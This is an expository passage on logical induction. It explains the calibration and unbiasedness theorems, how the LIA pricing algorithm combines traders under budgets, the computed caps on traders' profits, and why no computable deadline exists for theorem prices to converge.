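The base-rate theorem shows that when the answers follow a pattern, prices come to follow it too, while calibration concerns whether sentences are true as often as their prices imply. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of logical induction, gives the example of sentences that a logical inductor prices at about 30 cents. If the fraction of these that are true converges, it converges to about 30 percent. The Recurring Calibration theorem states this exactly for any price range that the market uses infinitely often, provided the theory proves or disproves every sentence.

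A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very good. Suppose it knows that 100 sentences are true and that 60 of another 100 are true, but not which 60. If it gives all 200 a probability of 80 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, since 160 of them are true. But anyone who can identify the first 100 can see that they are priced too low.

The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem addresses such cases by considering every weighting that an efficient rule can produce. The bias on day n is the weighted average of price minus truth:

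[w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n).

The theorem guarantees that this bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero. A weighting that counts only sentences within a certain price range recovers the calibration theorem. A weighting that counts only sentences the forecaster is sure of reveals the trick described in the previous paragraph, if the forecaster keeps using that trick.

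The proof starts from the assumption that, from some day on, prices are always too low by more than 2ε on average. For each later day k, there is a trader that starts on day k and buys ε/(k+1) of a share a day, scaled by that day's weight, until it has bought one share. The running average also includes the days before this trader started, when it could have missed gains of at most k·ε/(k+1). Its last purchase may be incomplete, which costs it at most another ε/(k+1). It therefore misses at most ε of a gain of at least 2ε, so it is certain to make at least ε eventually. Because each of these traders is guaranteed this profit, another trader can exploit the market by copying them while limiting their total unsettled investment.

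This argument works only if the bias lasts. With ε at 5 cents, the trader that starts on day 1,000 needs at least 20,020 days to buy its share, and by then prices might be too high on average instead of too low. The proof therefore rules out a bias that stays on one side of zero, but not one that keeps changing sign. Such a bias must pass close to zero each time it changes sign, because each new day changes the average less and less.

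### Ten thousand sentences with one answer

Such swings can happen even if every price is right. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in clusters, each ten times as large as the last, where all the sentences in a cluster have the same truth value. The first sentence says that the Ack(1, 1)th digit of π is even. Each of the next ten is equivalent to the claim that the Ack(2, 2)th digit is even, each of the next hundred to the same claim about the Ack(3, 3)th digit, and so on. A forecaster that cannot predict these digits should give every sentence in the later clusters a probability of 50 percent.

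Suppose the first 111 sentences are false, the next 1,000 are true, and the 10,000 after those are false. A forecaster assigns every sentence a probability of 50 percent. The table shows its record once the answers are known.

| Sentences counted | Fraction true | Price minus truth, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,111 | 90% | −40 points |
| First 2,000 | 50% | 0 |
| First 11,111 | 9% | +41 points |

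Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so the fraction never settles as long as both truth values keep appearing in later clusters. A forecaster that cannot predict the digits will look well calibrated only on the rare days when the fraction passes through 50 percent. If every sentence counts equally, a constant price of 30 cents would do just as well by this measure, because the fraction also passes through 30 percent repeatedly.

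The usual way to deal with correlated answers is to use conditional probabilities, pricing each sentence given the answers to all the earlier ones. But the n − 1 earlier sentences have 2^(n−1) possible combinations of answers, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that calculating an unconditional probability from so many conditional ones would add up exponentially many small errors. Since the unconditional price is usually what matters, they instead look for ways to choose which sentences to count.

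### Waiting for each answer before the next forecast

One solution is to count only sentences that are far enough apart for each answer to be available before the next forecast. The spacing comes from a deferral function f, which assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. A computer must be able to calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself, so that an efficient trader can recognize the day when it comes. For example, f(n) = 2^n meets this requirement.

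The Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem applies to weightings that count only the sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where these numbers keep increasing. If a computer can work out whether sentence f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), the bias converges to zero, without the swings that Recurring Unbiasedness allows. Of the theorems about base rates and bias, only this one requires earlier answers to be available before the next forecast.

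If finding the nth answer takes about 2^n steps, the sentences numbered 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, with each number equal to 2 raised to the power of the one before, are far enough apart. The buy-and-wait trader made purchases on these same days. The theorem concerns average prices on those days only, so it doesn't directly cover the 65,519 sentences between the 16th and the 65,536th.

The proof uses a trader that buys a share of sentence f(n) on day f(n) and resells it on day f(n+1). By then an efficient trader has had time to calculate whether the sentence is true, even if the list has not settled it, so the market price must be close to the sentence's true value. The trader therefore gets its money back in time for the next bet. Its wealth can also be calculated at that point, so it can bet a fixed fraction of it each time, as in Kelly betting.

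Suppose the trader starts with one dollar and always buys a tenth of a share for every dollar it has. The price is always 40 cents, and half of the sentences are true. The trader's wealth is multiplied by 1.06 when a sentence is true and by 0.96 when it is false, so one of each multiplies it by about 1.018. After 200 bets the trader has about $5.70. It can never lose more than the original dollar.

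Because gains and losses multiply, the trader's wealth on any day depends on the average bias up to that day. If that average keeps returning to the same negative value, it covers more bets each time, so the trader's wealth reaches ever higher peaks even if prices don't stay too low permanently. The theorem can therefore rule out a bias that keeps coming back, while the proof of Recurring Unbiasedness could rule out only one that never goes away.

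If no answer takes more than n rounds to arrive, a forecaster can cover every round instead of skipping most of them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes running n copies of the forecasting algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its answer before its next turn. If the regret of one copy grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, the total for n copies grows like n^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so a delay of 1,000 rounds multiplies the regret by ten. No fixed number of copies is enough if the kth answer takes 2^k rounds.

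*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives another way to handle late answers. It builds multicalibrated forecasts from a low-regret algorithm, and if that algorithm can handle late answers, so can the forecasting method. Multicalibrated forecasts must be unbiased on many overlapping groups of cases at once, much as a logical inductor must be on many weightings.

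### Pricing every sentence in a cluster

In the clusters example, waiting for feedback leaves most of the sentences uncovered. The 10,000 sentences that share a digit all come up for pricing by day 11,111, long before anyone could calculate that digit, so the market has to price them all without any feedback from the cluster.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, had already found that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero when delays are unbounded. The clusters show how this can happen. After the first 1,111 sentences in the table, a forecaster that always assigned 50 percent has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for one that always assigned 90 percent. Nobody could have known in advance that 90 percent would do better. The 2016 solution is to judge forecasts on sparse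 subsequences whose answers are independent. Forecasts can then converge to the best available predictions, though the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

The Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies theorem applies the same idea to logical inductors. It requires the answers to look random only under patient weightings, whose total weight on the days from n to f(n) never exceeds a fixed bound. If f(n) always falls after the end of the nth sentence's cluster, a patient weighting can give a cluster of 10,000 sentences no more total weight than a few individual sentences. Large clusters then no longer dominate the average, so the frequency of truth can settle at one half.

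The theorem also allows the base rate to change from one sentence to the next. For example, odd-numbered sentences might state that a distant digit is a 7, and even-numbered sentences that it is even, so the correct prices alternate between 10 and 50 cents. If the sentences are true at least as often as some changing rate, the theorem still makes that rate a lower bound on their prices in the long run.

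Its proof again limits the trader to one outstanding share, but a share of the ith sentence now counts as outstanding until day f(i) has arrived and the trader has confirmed that the sentence is settled. This makes the trader's purchases patient, so they are among the weightings under which the answers look random. The conclusion still covers every sentence in the sequence, because the trader can bet on any sentence the market misprices. If the digits at Ackermann positions are unpredictable, the day-n price of the nth sentence in the clusters approaches 50 cents as n grows, even though the market's record over all the sentences keeps swinging between far too high and far too low.

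## The pricing algorithm and its cap on traders' profits

The theorems about arbitrage and base rates hold for every logical inductor, however it computes its prices. To prove that one exists, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LIA, that simulates a growing set of traders and sets each day's prices so that together they gain almost nothing. MarketMaker finds prices that defeat a single trader, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one for MarketMaker to defeat. Each trader has a single budget for all its bets, so a loss on one question can reduce its influence on all the others. The outcome of one question can therefore change the prices of open questions even when no logical link between them allows arbitrage.

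### Finding prices that defeat one trader

MarketMaker receives a trader's rule for the day rather than a fixed order, so it can work out what the trader would do at any prices. It searches for prices at which the trader makes no trades, except perhaps buying shares at a dollar or selling them at zero. Those trades can't make money, because a share is never worth more than a dollar or less than zero.

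To show that these prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that turns one set of prices into another. For each sentence φ in the trader's order,

new price of φ = old price of φ + shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices.

Sales count as negative purchases, and the map replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Adding a number of shares to a price has no economic meaning, but it makes the map's fixed points useful. A fixed point is a set of prices that the map leaves unchanged. If the trader buys φ at a fixed point, the price of φ must already be 1, since otherwise the map would raise it, and if the trader sells φ, the price must already be 0.

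Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. When only one sentence is being priced, the map's graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the map's output equals its input. The theory requires the traders' rules to be continuous because this makes the map continuous.

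For example, the trader that arbitrages φ against "not not φ" places an order in each sentence whose size equals the price gap in dollars. At prices of 50 and 60 cents, the map raises the first price by 10 cents and lowers the second by 10, which swaps them. Its fixed points are all the pairs of equal prices, so this trader forces the two sentences to the same price without determining what that price is. Now suppose a trader responds to the refutation of B by buying 1 − a − c shares each of A and C, where a and c are their prices in dollars. The fixed points are then exactly the pairs of prices that add up to a dollar.

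Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding a fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may never reach one. For example, if a trader buys 3 × (0.6 − price) shares, the fixed point is 60 cents, but starting from 50 cents the map gives 80, 20, 100 and 0, then alternates between 100 and 0 forever. MarketMaker instead searches through all lists of rational prices one by one. On day n, it accepts the first list at which the trader's order would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. Only the truth values of the sentences in the order matter, so each check is finite.

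The tolerance allows a wide range of prices in the early days. If the only trader buys 0.9 − p shares at price p, any price from about 59 cents to a dollar is acceptable on day 3, when the tolerance is 12.5 cents. By day 20, the price must be within a thousandth of a cent of 90 cents.

The daily tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than one dollar over any number of days. So whatever the trader does, its total gain against these prices stays below a dollar, and it cannot exploit them. This result is the MarketMaker Inexploitability lemma. It holds for every assignment of truth values, even contradictory ones, so MarketMaker can set prices without using the list of proven sentences.

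### Budgets

MarketMaker can limit one trader's profits, but a logical inductor has to limit the profits of every efficient trader at once. Adding their orders together and treating the sum as one trader isn't enough, because one trader's losses can cancel another's gains. If one trader gains a dollar a day while another loses a dollar a day, the sum gains nothing, so MarketMaker could set prices that the first trader exploits.

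Budgeter prevents this by running a trader with a fixed budget of b dollars. Each day, it values the trader's holdings in every plausible world to find how much of the budget is left there. If the new order could lose more than that amount in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales the whole order down until the remaining budget covers the loss in every one. For example, a trader with a one-dollar budget that is down 70 cents in some plausible world has 30 cents left there. If its next order could lose 60 cents in the same world, Budgeter halves the order.

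Budgeter also tracks what the trader would have lost without scaling. If on any day that loss reaches b dollars in some world that is plausible that day, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders, even if a proof eventually rules out that world and the bets turn out to be good ones. A trader whose possible losses never reach b dollars trades exactly as it would have without Budgeter.

Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the list of proven sentences. A new proof can affect prices by ruling out worlds, which changes how much traders can bet. In the example of A, B and C, a pair of A and C costs 70 cents and is worth nothing if B is true. A trader with a fresh one-dollar budget can afford fewer than one and a half pairs. Once B is disproved on the list, a pair at that price can no longer lose money, so Budgeter lets the trader buy any number of them. A trader's program may also search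 for proofs itself, within its time limit.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can reliably determine which other programs always finish in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard workaround: they list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop the program on day n if it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid trading rule by then places no order that day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

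The trader at position k on the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm opens an account for it with each whole-dollar budget b, and adds all the accounts' orders together using weights that shrink as k and b grow:

firm's order on day n = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (day-n order of trader k with budget b).

The weights add up to 1. An account with budget b can lose at most b dollars before weighting, so the firm can lose at most two dollars in total, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all traders k and budgets b. The program can compute the firm's combined order despite the infinitely many budgets, because only n traders are active on day n and, for each of them, all sufficiently large budgets lead to the same order and can be treated as one term.

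Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. The trader can lose only a limited amount, so one of its accounts has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that account's unlimited profit and loses at most two dollars on everything else, so the firm exploits the market too. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the Trading Firm Dominance lemma.

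Each day, LIA runs TradingFirm on the price history and then runs MarketMaker on the result:

prices on day n = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(earlier prices), earlier prices).

MarketMaker's prices keep the firm's total gain below a dollar, so the firm can't exploit them. By the dominance lemma, no efficient trader can either, so LIA is a logical inductor.

### How outcomes affect unrelated questions

Suppose traders 2 and 3 are the only ones that bet on a sentence φ. At price p, trader 2 buys 0.9 − p shares and trader 3 buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. In effect, trader 2 treats φ as 90 percent likely and trader 3 treats it as 30 percent likely. The weights of all the accounts of trader k add up to 2^(−k), so trader 2 has a total weight of 1/4 and trader 3 has 1/8. Their orders cancel when

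(1/4)(0.9 − p) + (1/8)(0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.70.

At 70 cents, trader 2's accounts together buy a twentieth of a share, and trader 3's accounts sell a twentieth. After the earliest days, MarketMaker has to set the price very close to 70 cents.

Now suppose trader 3 had already been betting on other matters before it first traded φ. It staked 10 cents on one sentence at a time, and the list settled the first nine bets against it. With its tenth stake, its worst possible total reached minus one dollar, and Budgeter closed its one-dollar account. That account carried half of trader 3's weight, leaving 1/16 for the rest. The orders on φ now cancel when

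(1/4)(0.9 − p) + (1/16)(0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.78.

The price of φ is 8 cents higher because trader 3, who also bet on φ, lost money on nine bets about other sentences. Nobody has proved anything about φ, and no sentence on the list connects it with those nine bets.

For instance, trader 2 might be a program that gives a 90 percent probability to any conjecture that has held in every case tested so far, while trader 3 gives the same conjectures 30 percent. If mathematicians prove several of them, trader 3 loses money, and the prices of the other well-tested conjectures rise. Similarly, in the example of A, B and C, traders that bet heavily on B lose money when B is refuted, so they can have less influence on how the market divides B's 30 cents between A and C.

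A trader's total weight halves for every dollar of possible loss, falling to 1/1,024 of its original value after ten dollars. LIA never raises the weight again, so a successful trader gains influence only if its program places larger orders after winning. Budgeter allows larger orders because winnings add to the money the trader can afford to lose.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) considers a market where traders bet in proportion to their wealth, using the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of their money. When a trader gives a sentence probability q and the market price is p, its wealth is multiplied by q/p if the sentence is true and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is false. Bayes' theorem would update the probability that this trader is the one to believe by the same factors. The market price is the average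 of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose trader 2 has two dollars, trader 3 has one, and both follow the Kelly rule. They also disagree about an unrelated sentence ψ, which trader 2 considers 80 percent likely and trader 3 considers 40 percent likely. The price of ψ is then about 67 cents. Trader 2 stakes 80 cents on ψ, trader 3 stakes 40 cents against it, and the winner takes the $1.20.

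| | Trader 2 has | Trader 3 has | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ψ is settled | $2.00 | $1.00 | 70 cents |
| If ψ is true | $2.40 | $0.60 | 78 cents |
| If ψ is false | $1.20 | $1.80 | 54 cents |

One of the two outcomes for ψ raises the price of φ from 70 cents to 78. Weighted by the market's odds for ψ, the two possible new prices still average 70 cents, so the expected change in φ's price is zero.

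LIA follows this pattern only roughly. It reduces weights in steps of one half, and it counts losses in the worst plausible world, even while the bets are open. Its list of traders also contains programs that copy trader 3's orders on φ and make no other bets. These copies lose nothing when trader 3's other bets fail, so they hold the price of φ down. How far φ moves depends on where the general program and its narrower copies appear on the list. The criterion doesn't require the price of any one sentence to move this way, because a market can change its prices on any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor.

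### How much a trader can earn

The logical induction criterion allows a market to lose any finite amount to a trader, but with LIA it is possible to calculate a limit. On any day and in any plausible world, the firm's total gain is below one dollar. All its accounts other than that of trader k with budget b are down by at most two dollars in total. The firm's share of that one account's profit must therefore be less than three dollars:

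2^(−k−b) × profit < 3, so profit < 3 × 2^(k+b).

This cap is calculated from the two lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues use to show that profits are finite. It applies to everything the trader does from day k on, as long as the trader's possible losses never reach b dollars.

If the trader gains at least ε on every share that settles, then on a day when all its shares are settled, it can have at most 3 × 2^(k+b)/ε shares. For the trader at position 10 with a budget of one dollar, the profit cap is $6,144, so if ε is 10 cents, it can have at most 61,440 settled shares on such a day. The next table gives the cap for other positions with the same budget and profit per share.

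| Position on the list | Largest possible profit | Settled shares at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 |
| 20 | about $6.3 million | about 63 million |
| 50 | about $6.8 quadrillion | about 68 quadrillion |

The cap limits the number of settled shares rather than the number of days. For example, if the nth answer arrives on day 2^n, the buy-and-wait trader has settled only four shares by day 65,536. Even the trader at position 10 might keep finding underpriced sentences for longer than anyone could wait.

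Arbitrage is different, because the profit on each purchase is known immediately. Suppose the trader at position 10 starts buying pairs of A and C on the day after the list refutes B, and LIA keeps their combined price at 70 cents. If the trader buys one pair a day, it reaches its cap of $6,144 after 20,480 days. If it doubles its order every day, it would have made $4,914.90 after 14 days and $9,830.10 after 15, which is above the cap, so the price cannot stay at 70 cents for all 15 days. In general, a doubling trader with a one-dollar budget limits a 30-cent gap to about k + 4 days. These limits count from the arrival of the refutation, which they don't help to predict.

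These figures depend heavily on the order of the list. If it runs from shorter programs to longer ones, even a 10-bit program is at position 1,024 or later. Its profit cap in dollars has at least 310 digits, and it can't place an order before day 1,024. Useful trading programs are much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues say they optimized their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency, and that the choice of list strongly affects the algorithm's running time.

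The proof works with any computable ordering of the traders. Someone who cared about one pattern could move the trader that enforces it to first place, which would reduce that trader's cap to $12. Each trader previously ahead of it would move back one place, and its cap would double.

Weights that shrink more slowly would help many traders at once. For example, 1/(k(k+1)) could replace 2^(−k), because these numbers also add up to 1, which keeps the firm's possible loss at two dollars. The cap would then be 3 × k(k+1) × 2^b, or about $6.3 million for the trader at position 1,024 with a one-dollar budget. The result would still be a logical inductor, so the enormous caps come partly from a convenient choice of weights. The trader at position 1,024 still couldn't start until day 1,024 unless the firm also admitted traders faster.

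### Why the approach works

Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that part of their approach's success comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run, considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data, gives simpler ones more weight, and shifts weight toward those that predict well. LIA mixes experts in a similar way, but applies the method to Gaifman's problem of assigning coherent probabilities to all logical sentences. The mixture is important for proving that a logical inductor exists. The proofs of coherence and calibration use only the logical induction criterion, so they would hold for a logical inductor built another way.

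"Logical Induction" also credits the small size of the traders, each of which can correct a single inconsistency without predicting anything. By combining many such traders, LIA can respect complicated relationships that no single trader tracks.

Their remaining explanation is continuity, for which they have an argument as well as a conjecture. If traders' rules were discontinuous in the price of χ, the sentence about its own price, they might trade at every price, and MarketMaker's search could then fail. With continuous rules, the search always succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, in their Paradox Resistance theorem, that if the nth sentence states that its own price on day n will be below 80 cents, a logical inductor's price for it on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price ends up slightly above or below 80 cents, but no efficient trader can make unlimited money by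 guessing which.

Other designs might also work. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that traders could submit a set of acceptable trades at each price instead of a single order. Or traders might see random samples of "true" and "false", drawn using the prices as probabilities, instead of the prices themselves. The sentences don't have to be about mathematics. If they describe the pixels of a webcam image, the same algorithm learns to predict patterns in the video.

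In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), Wentworth asks whether every logical inductor is a market of this kind, even if its program doesn't simulate traders. Wentworth starts from any sequence of prices that a trader T cannot exploit and adds a second trader, M, that always places the opposite order. The two orders cancel at the given prices, so a market containing T and M could have produced those prices.

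M could cancel T's orders at any prices, including exploitable ones, so the argument depends on budgets. If T exploits the prices, M's losses have no limit and it eventually runs out of money. If T cannot exploit them, its gains and M's losses are limited, so M can have a budget large enough to keep trading forever. Wentworth extends this to all efficient traders at once by letting M take the opposite side of their combined orders, and says this works as long as their total budget is finite.

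The extension works if each trader's weight is small enough compared with its own largest gain. Such weights always exist, although they may not be computable. A finite total budget is not enough, because infinitely many traders can gain an unlimited amount together even if each one's gains are limited. For example, if the kth trader has a budget of 2^(−k) dollars and eventually gains one dollar, the budgets total one dollar but M's losses grow without limit.

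A reader commented on Wentworth's post that LIA has no trader on the other side. It has a single combined trader and a program, MarketMaker, that sets prices against it. Most of the trading happens inside the combined trader, where one member trader's purchase offsets another's sale. MarketMaker takes the other side of whatever remains, and its total loss is always below one dollar.

Wentworth also points out that M can be chosen very freely. M places whatever orders the given prices require, so the result describes a logical inductor's prices without explaining how the inductor arrived at them. The result also doesn't limit how slowly a logical inductor can respond to a proof. A market that corrects the prices of A and C within 15 days and one that takes a million years can both be represented this way, each with a different M.

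## Why no deadline for a price can be computed

If the theory proves a sentence, a logical inductor's price for that sentence eventually rises above 90 cents and stays there. If we knew a deadline for this, we could conclude that any sentence still priced below 90 cents after its deadline is not a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can supply such deadlines for every sentence. Their result holds for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe all computations, such as Peano arithmetic. For LIA, we can still put an upper bound on the number of days a price stays wrong after a trader has verified the proof.

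### A deadline would reveal what is provable

Suppose a program f takes any sentence φ and any margin ε and returns a day f(φ, ε). If φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. If φ is not a theorem, f can return any number. One could then find out whether the theory proves φ by running two searches side by side:

- A proof search goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of φ.
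- A price search calculates the market's prices and stops if φ misses a deadline. This means finding a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the proof search eventually stops, but the price search runs forever because a theorem meets all its deadlines. If φ is not a theorem, the proof search runs forever, but the price search stops because a logical inductor's limiting price for an unprovable sentence is below a dollar, by the Non-Dogmatism theorem. If the limit is 97 cents, for example, the price eventually stays below 98 cents, so φ misses its deadline for b = 50.

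One of the searches therefore always stops and gives the right answer. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether such a theory proves it, so f cannot be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result the Uncomputable Convergence Rates proposition.

Each theorem has a last day on which its price is 90 cents or less. A program could simply print that day for one particular theorem, but the proposition rules out a single program that finds it for every theorem.

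The proof uses deadlines for every margin, but even the deadlines for 90 cents alone cannot be computed. If they could, then given a sentence and its negation, one could wait until both deadlines had passed, and then until a day when at least one of the two cost 90 cents or less. That day must come, because their limiting prices add up to a dollar. A sentence priced that low after its deadline could not be a theorem. This would separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which is also impossible for any program.

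The same obstacle applies to the Provability Induction theorem, under which the market learns to price sequences of theorems near a dollar. A sequence may repeat a single theorem forever, so a general way to calculate when the market has learned to price a sequence would also give a deadline for that theorem.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves, without using markets, that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic to whatever accuracy is requested. With such a program, one could go through the sentences in order and mark each one true or false, always picking an answer that had a positive probability together with the earlier answers. This would give a complete and consistent set of answers to every arithmetical question, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no program can produce. A logical inductor's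 limiting prices are coherent, so no program can calculate how long prices take to come within a given distance of their limits.

A program can approach some coherent probabilities without a known rate of convergence, but Mercier and colleagues call these "wholly unsatisfying". At any stage, the user doesn't know how far the current value is from the right one, or whether it is too high or too low. In statistics, by contrast, large-sample theory often gives a rate. Their criticism applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices. But a program can calculate the inductor's daily prices exactly, though they need not be coherent on any particular day.

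### The wait for a proof and the errors after it

The cap on traders' profits in LIA gives computable limits on some pricing errors. This doesn't contradict the proposition, as we can see by splitting the delay into the time before and the time after a trader verifies that the list contains φ.

There is no computable bound on the wait until a provable sentence φ enters the list. In the standard example, φ enters on day L if its shortest proof has L characters. If a program could calculate an upper limit on L from φ alone, it could also decide whether φ is provable by checking every string up to that length.

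After that day, a trader can limit the number of errors. On each day n, this trader spends n steps running the program that generates the list, and collects the sentences it finds there. It buys any of these that cost less than 95 cents, and phases in its orders so that they reach full size at 90. The full size is one share plus the number of shares it has already bought, so it at least doubles after every day on which some verified sentence costs 90 cents or less. The purchases carry no risk, because these sentences are true in every plausible world. After m such days, the trader has made at least

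10 cents × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1)) = 10 cents × (2^m − 1).

If the trader is at position k on LIA's list of traders, its one-dollar account must make less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. So from day k on, there are at most k + 5 days on which some sentence the trader has verified costs 90 cents or less. This limit covers all sentences together. Raising the threshold from 90 cents to 99 adds only four days if the trader's position stays the same.

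These limits, like the caps on profits, depend on the traders' order and weights. If the trader came first, there would be at most six such days. If it came at position 2^1,000, as a 1,000-bit program might, the limit would have 302 digits. Weights of 1/(k(k+1)), which shrink more slowly, would reduce that limit to 2,005 days, but the trader still couldn't start until day 2^1,000.

A theorem can also enter the list long before a trader can verify it. To generate the standard list of theorems for day 100, a program must check every string of up to 100 characters. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 such strings, so the trader may need that many days to confirm a theorem listed on day 100. Another trader could check the theorem quickly if its program contained the proof, but such a long program would put it very late on the list of traders. If the list of theorems is quick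 to read, as a database of checked proofs would be, the trader can verify new entries almost immediately.

Even after a sentence φ is verified, a limit on the number of pricing errors doesn't give the date of the last one. The price of φ could stay near a dollar for a billion days and then drop for a single day. For instance, a trader might be programmed to sell φ cheaply on day 10^100, in orders large enough to move the price. Such traders lose money, so this can happen only a limited number of times, but someone who has seen two errors can't tell whether a third is coming.

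*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes a similar gap in E. Mark Gold's classic model of learning. A learner receives a sequence one term at a time and, after each term, guesses which program produces it. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program, but it may never be able to determine that it has made its last change.

### Ruining any finite stretch of prices

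The limit of k + 5 days comes from how LIA works. The logical induction criterion alone guarantees much less, because a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the Closure under Finite Perturbations theorem.

One could therefore set all of LIA's prices to zero for the first 10^100 days and still have a logical inductor. During that time, a trader could buy one share of φ and one of "not φ" for free every day, and be guaranteed 10^100 dollars. This profit is finite, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

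The proof matches each trader that exploits one market with a counterpart that exploits the other. The counterpart can't always run the same program, because a trader's order every day might depend on the price of φ on day 1, which could be 50 cents in one market and zero in the other. So the counterpart's program stores the prices from the first trader's market for the altered days. Only finitely many days are altered, so the program remains efficient.

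A given logical inductor has correct deadlines, though no program can calculate them all. No set of deadlines is correct for every logical inductor, because for any theorem and any proposed deadline, some logical inductor prices that theorem at zero the day after that deadline.

Changes on finitely many days can also improve a market. Someone could store the answers to every question that mathematicians have settled so far and use them as prices for the first thousand days. Early prices, good or bad, therefore don't show whether a market meets the criterion. To guarantee accurate prices by a given date, one has to know more about the algorithm that produces them.

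### Does the market outpace deduction?

Garrabrant and colleagues often describe logical inductors as outpacing deduction. One of their examples is a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the theory can't prove this in general. Suppose the list settles the output on input n only on day f(n), when the program finishes running. For large enough n, the market price of the claim that this output is 0, 1 or 2 is near a dollar by day n, which is f(n) − n days before the list confirms the claim.

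"Logical Induction" compares a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan made without proof. Once Hardy has verified enough of them, he starts to trust the later ones, even if their proofs would be extremely long.

The market also learns to price at least two new sentences a day correctly, because the even-numbered sentences in an efficiently computable sequence form another such sequence, as do the odd-numbered ones. The same argument works for the sentence numbered n², or 10n³ + 3, on day n.

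But days don't measure computing time. To set each day's prices, LIA has to compute that day's list of proven sentences, run its traders and search for prices, so computing the prices always takes more work than computing the list alone. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal".

Someone with the same computer might therefore do better by looking for a proof. Suppose finding a proof of the nth sentence takes 2^n steps and running the market through day n takes 2^(2^n) steps. For the tenth sentence, finding the proof takes 1,024 steps, while computing the price takes a 309-digit number of steps. The proof comes far sooner on a real computer, even though the price may come first when time is measured in market days.

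Provability Induction holds however fast the proofs grow, which answers this objection. Let T(n) be the number of steps that a particular logical inductor takes to run through day n. T is computable, since one can run the inductor and count the steps. Let the nth sentence state that it has no proof of T(n) or fewer characters. Such sentences can be written using Gödel's method for self-reference.

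If the sentence had such a short proof, it would be false, and the theory could refute it by checking that proof. The theory would then contradict itself. So if the theory is consistent, the sentence is true. The theory can prove it by checking every string of up to T(n) characters, but every proof of it must be longer than T(n) characters.

These sentences are quick to write, because each needs only a description of the program for T and the number n. They therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and the market learns to price the nth one near a dollar by day n. The market does this in T(n) steps, fewer than it takes to write out a proof.

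So the market can be faster than deduction in computing time as well as in days, but the theorem guarantees this only for proofs that grow faster than the market's enormous running time. Even then, it guarantees a good price only after some unknown point in the sequence. For a conjecture that an ordinary proof search could settle, running a logical inductor may be much slower.

### Later work on speed

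Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between how long a market takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to converge, but they left measuring it to later work. Little work on the question has appeared since, and most of it concerns related systems or gives no rate of convergence.

Which traders a logical inductor can resist depends on what counts as a day. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, keeping only the prices from day 2^(2^n) for each n (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) turns an ordinary logical inductor into one that even exponential-time traders can't exploit, relative to the list on the same days. Resisting stronger traders therefore doesn't require a new market, but it does mean waiting much longer for each price, since the fifth day of the new sequence is day 4,294,967,296 of the old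 one.

Another idea is to concentrate on a single question, which LIA can't do. Someone interested only in Goldbach's conjecture must run it on everything else too. *variations of the garrabrant inductor* suggests running the traders on the chosen sentence first, then on other sentences according to how much they influence its price. Its author expects it would be hard to prove that this settles the question sooner, and doesn't know whether it would work in practice.

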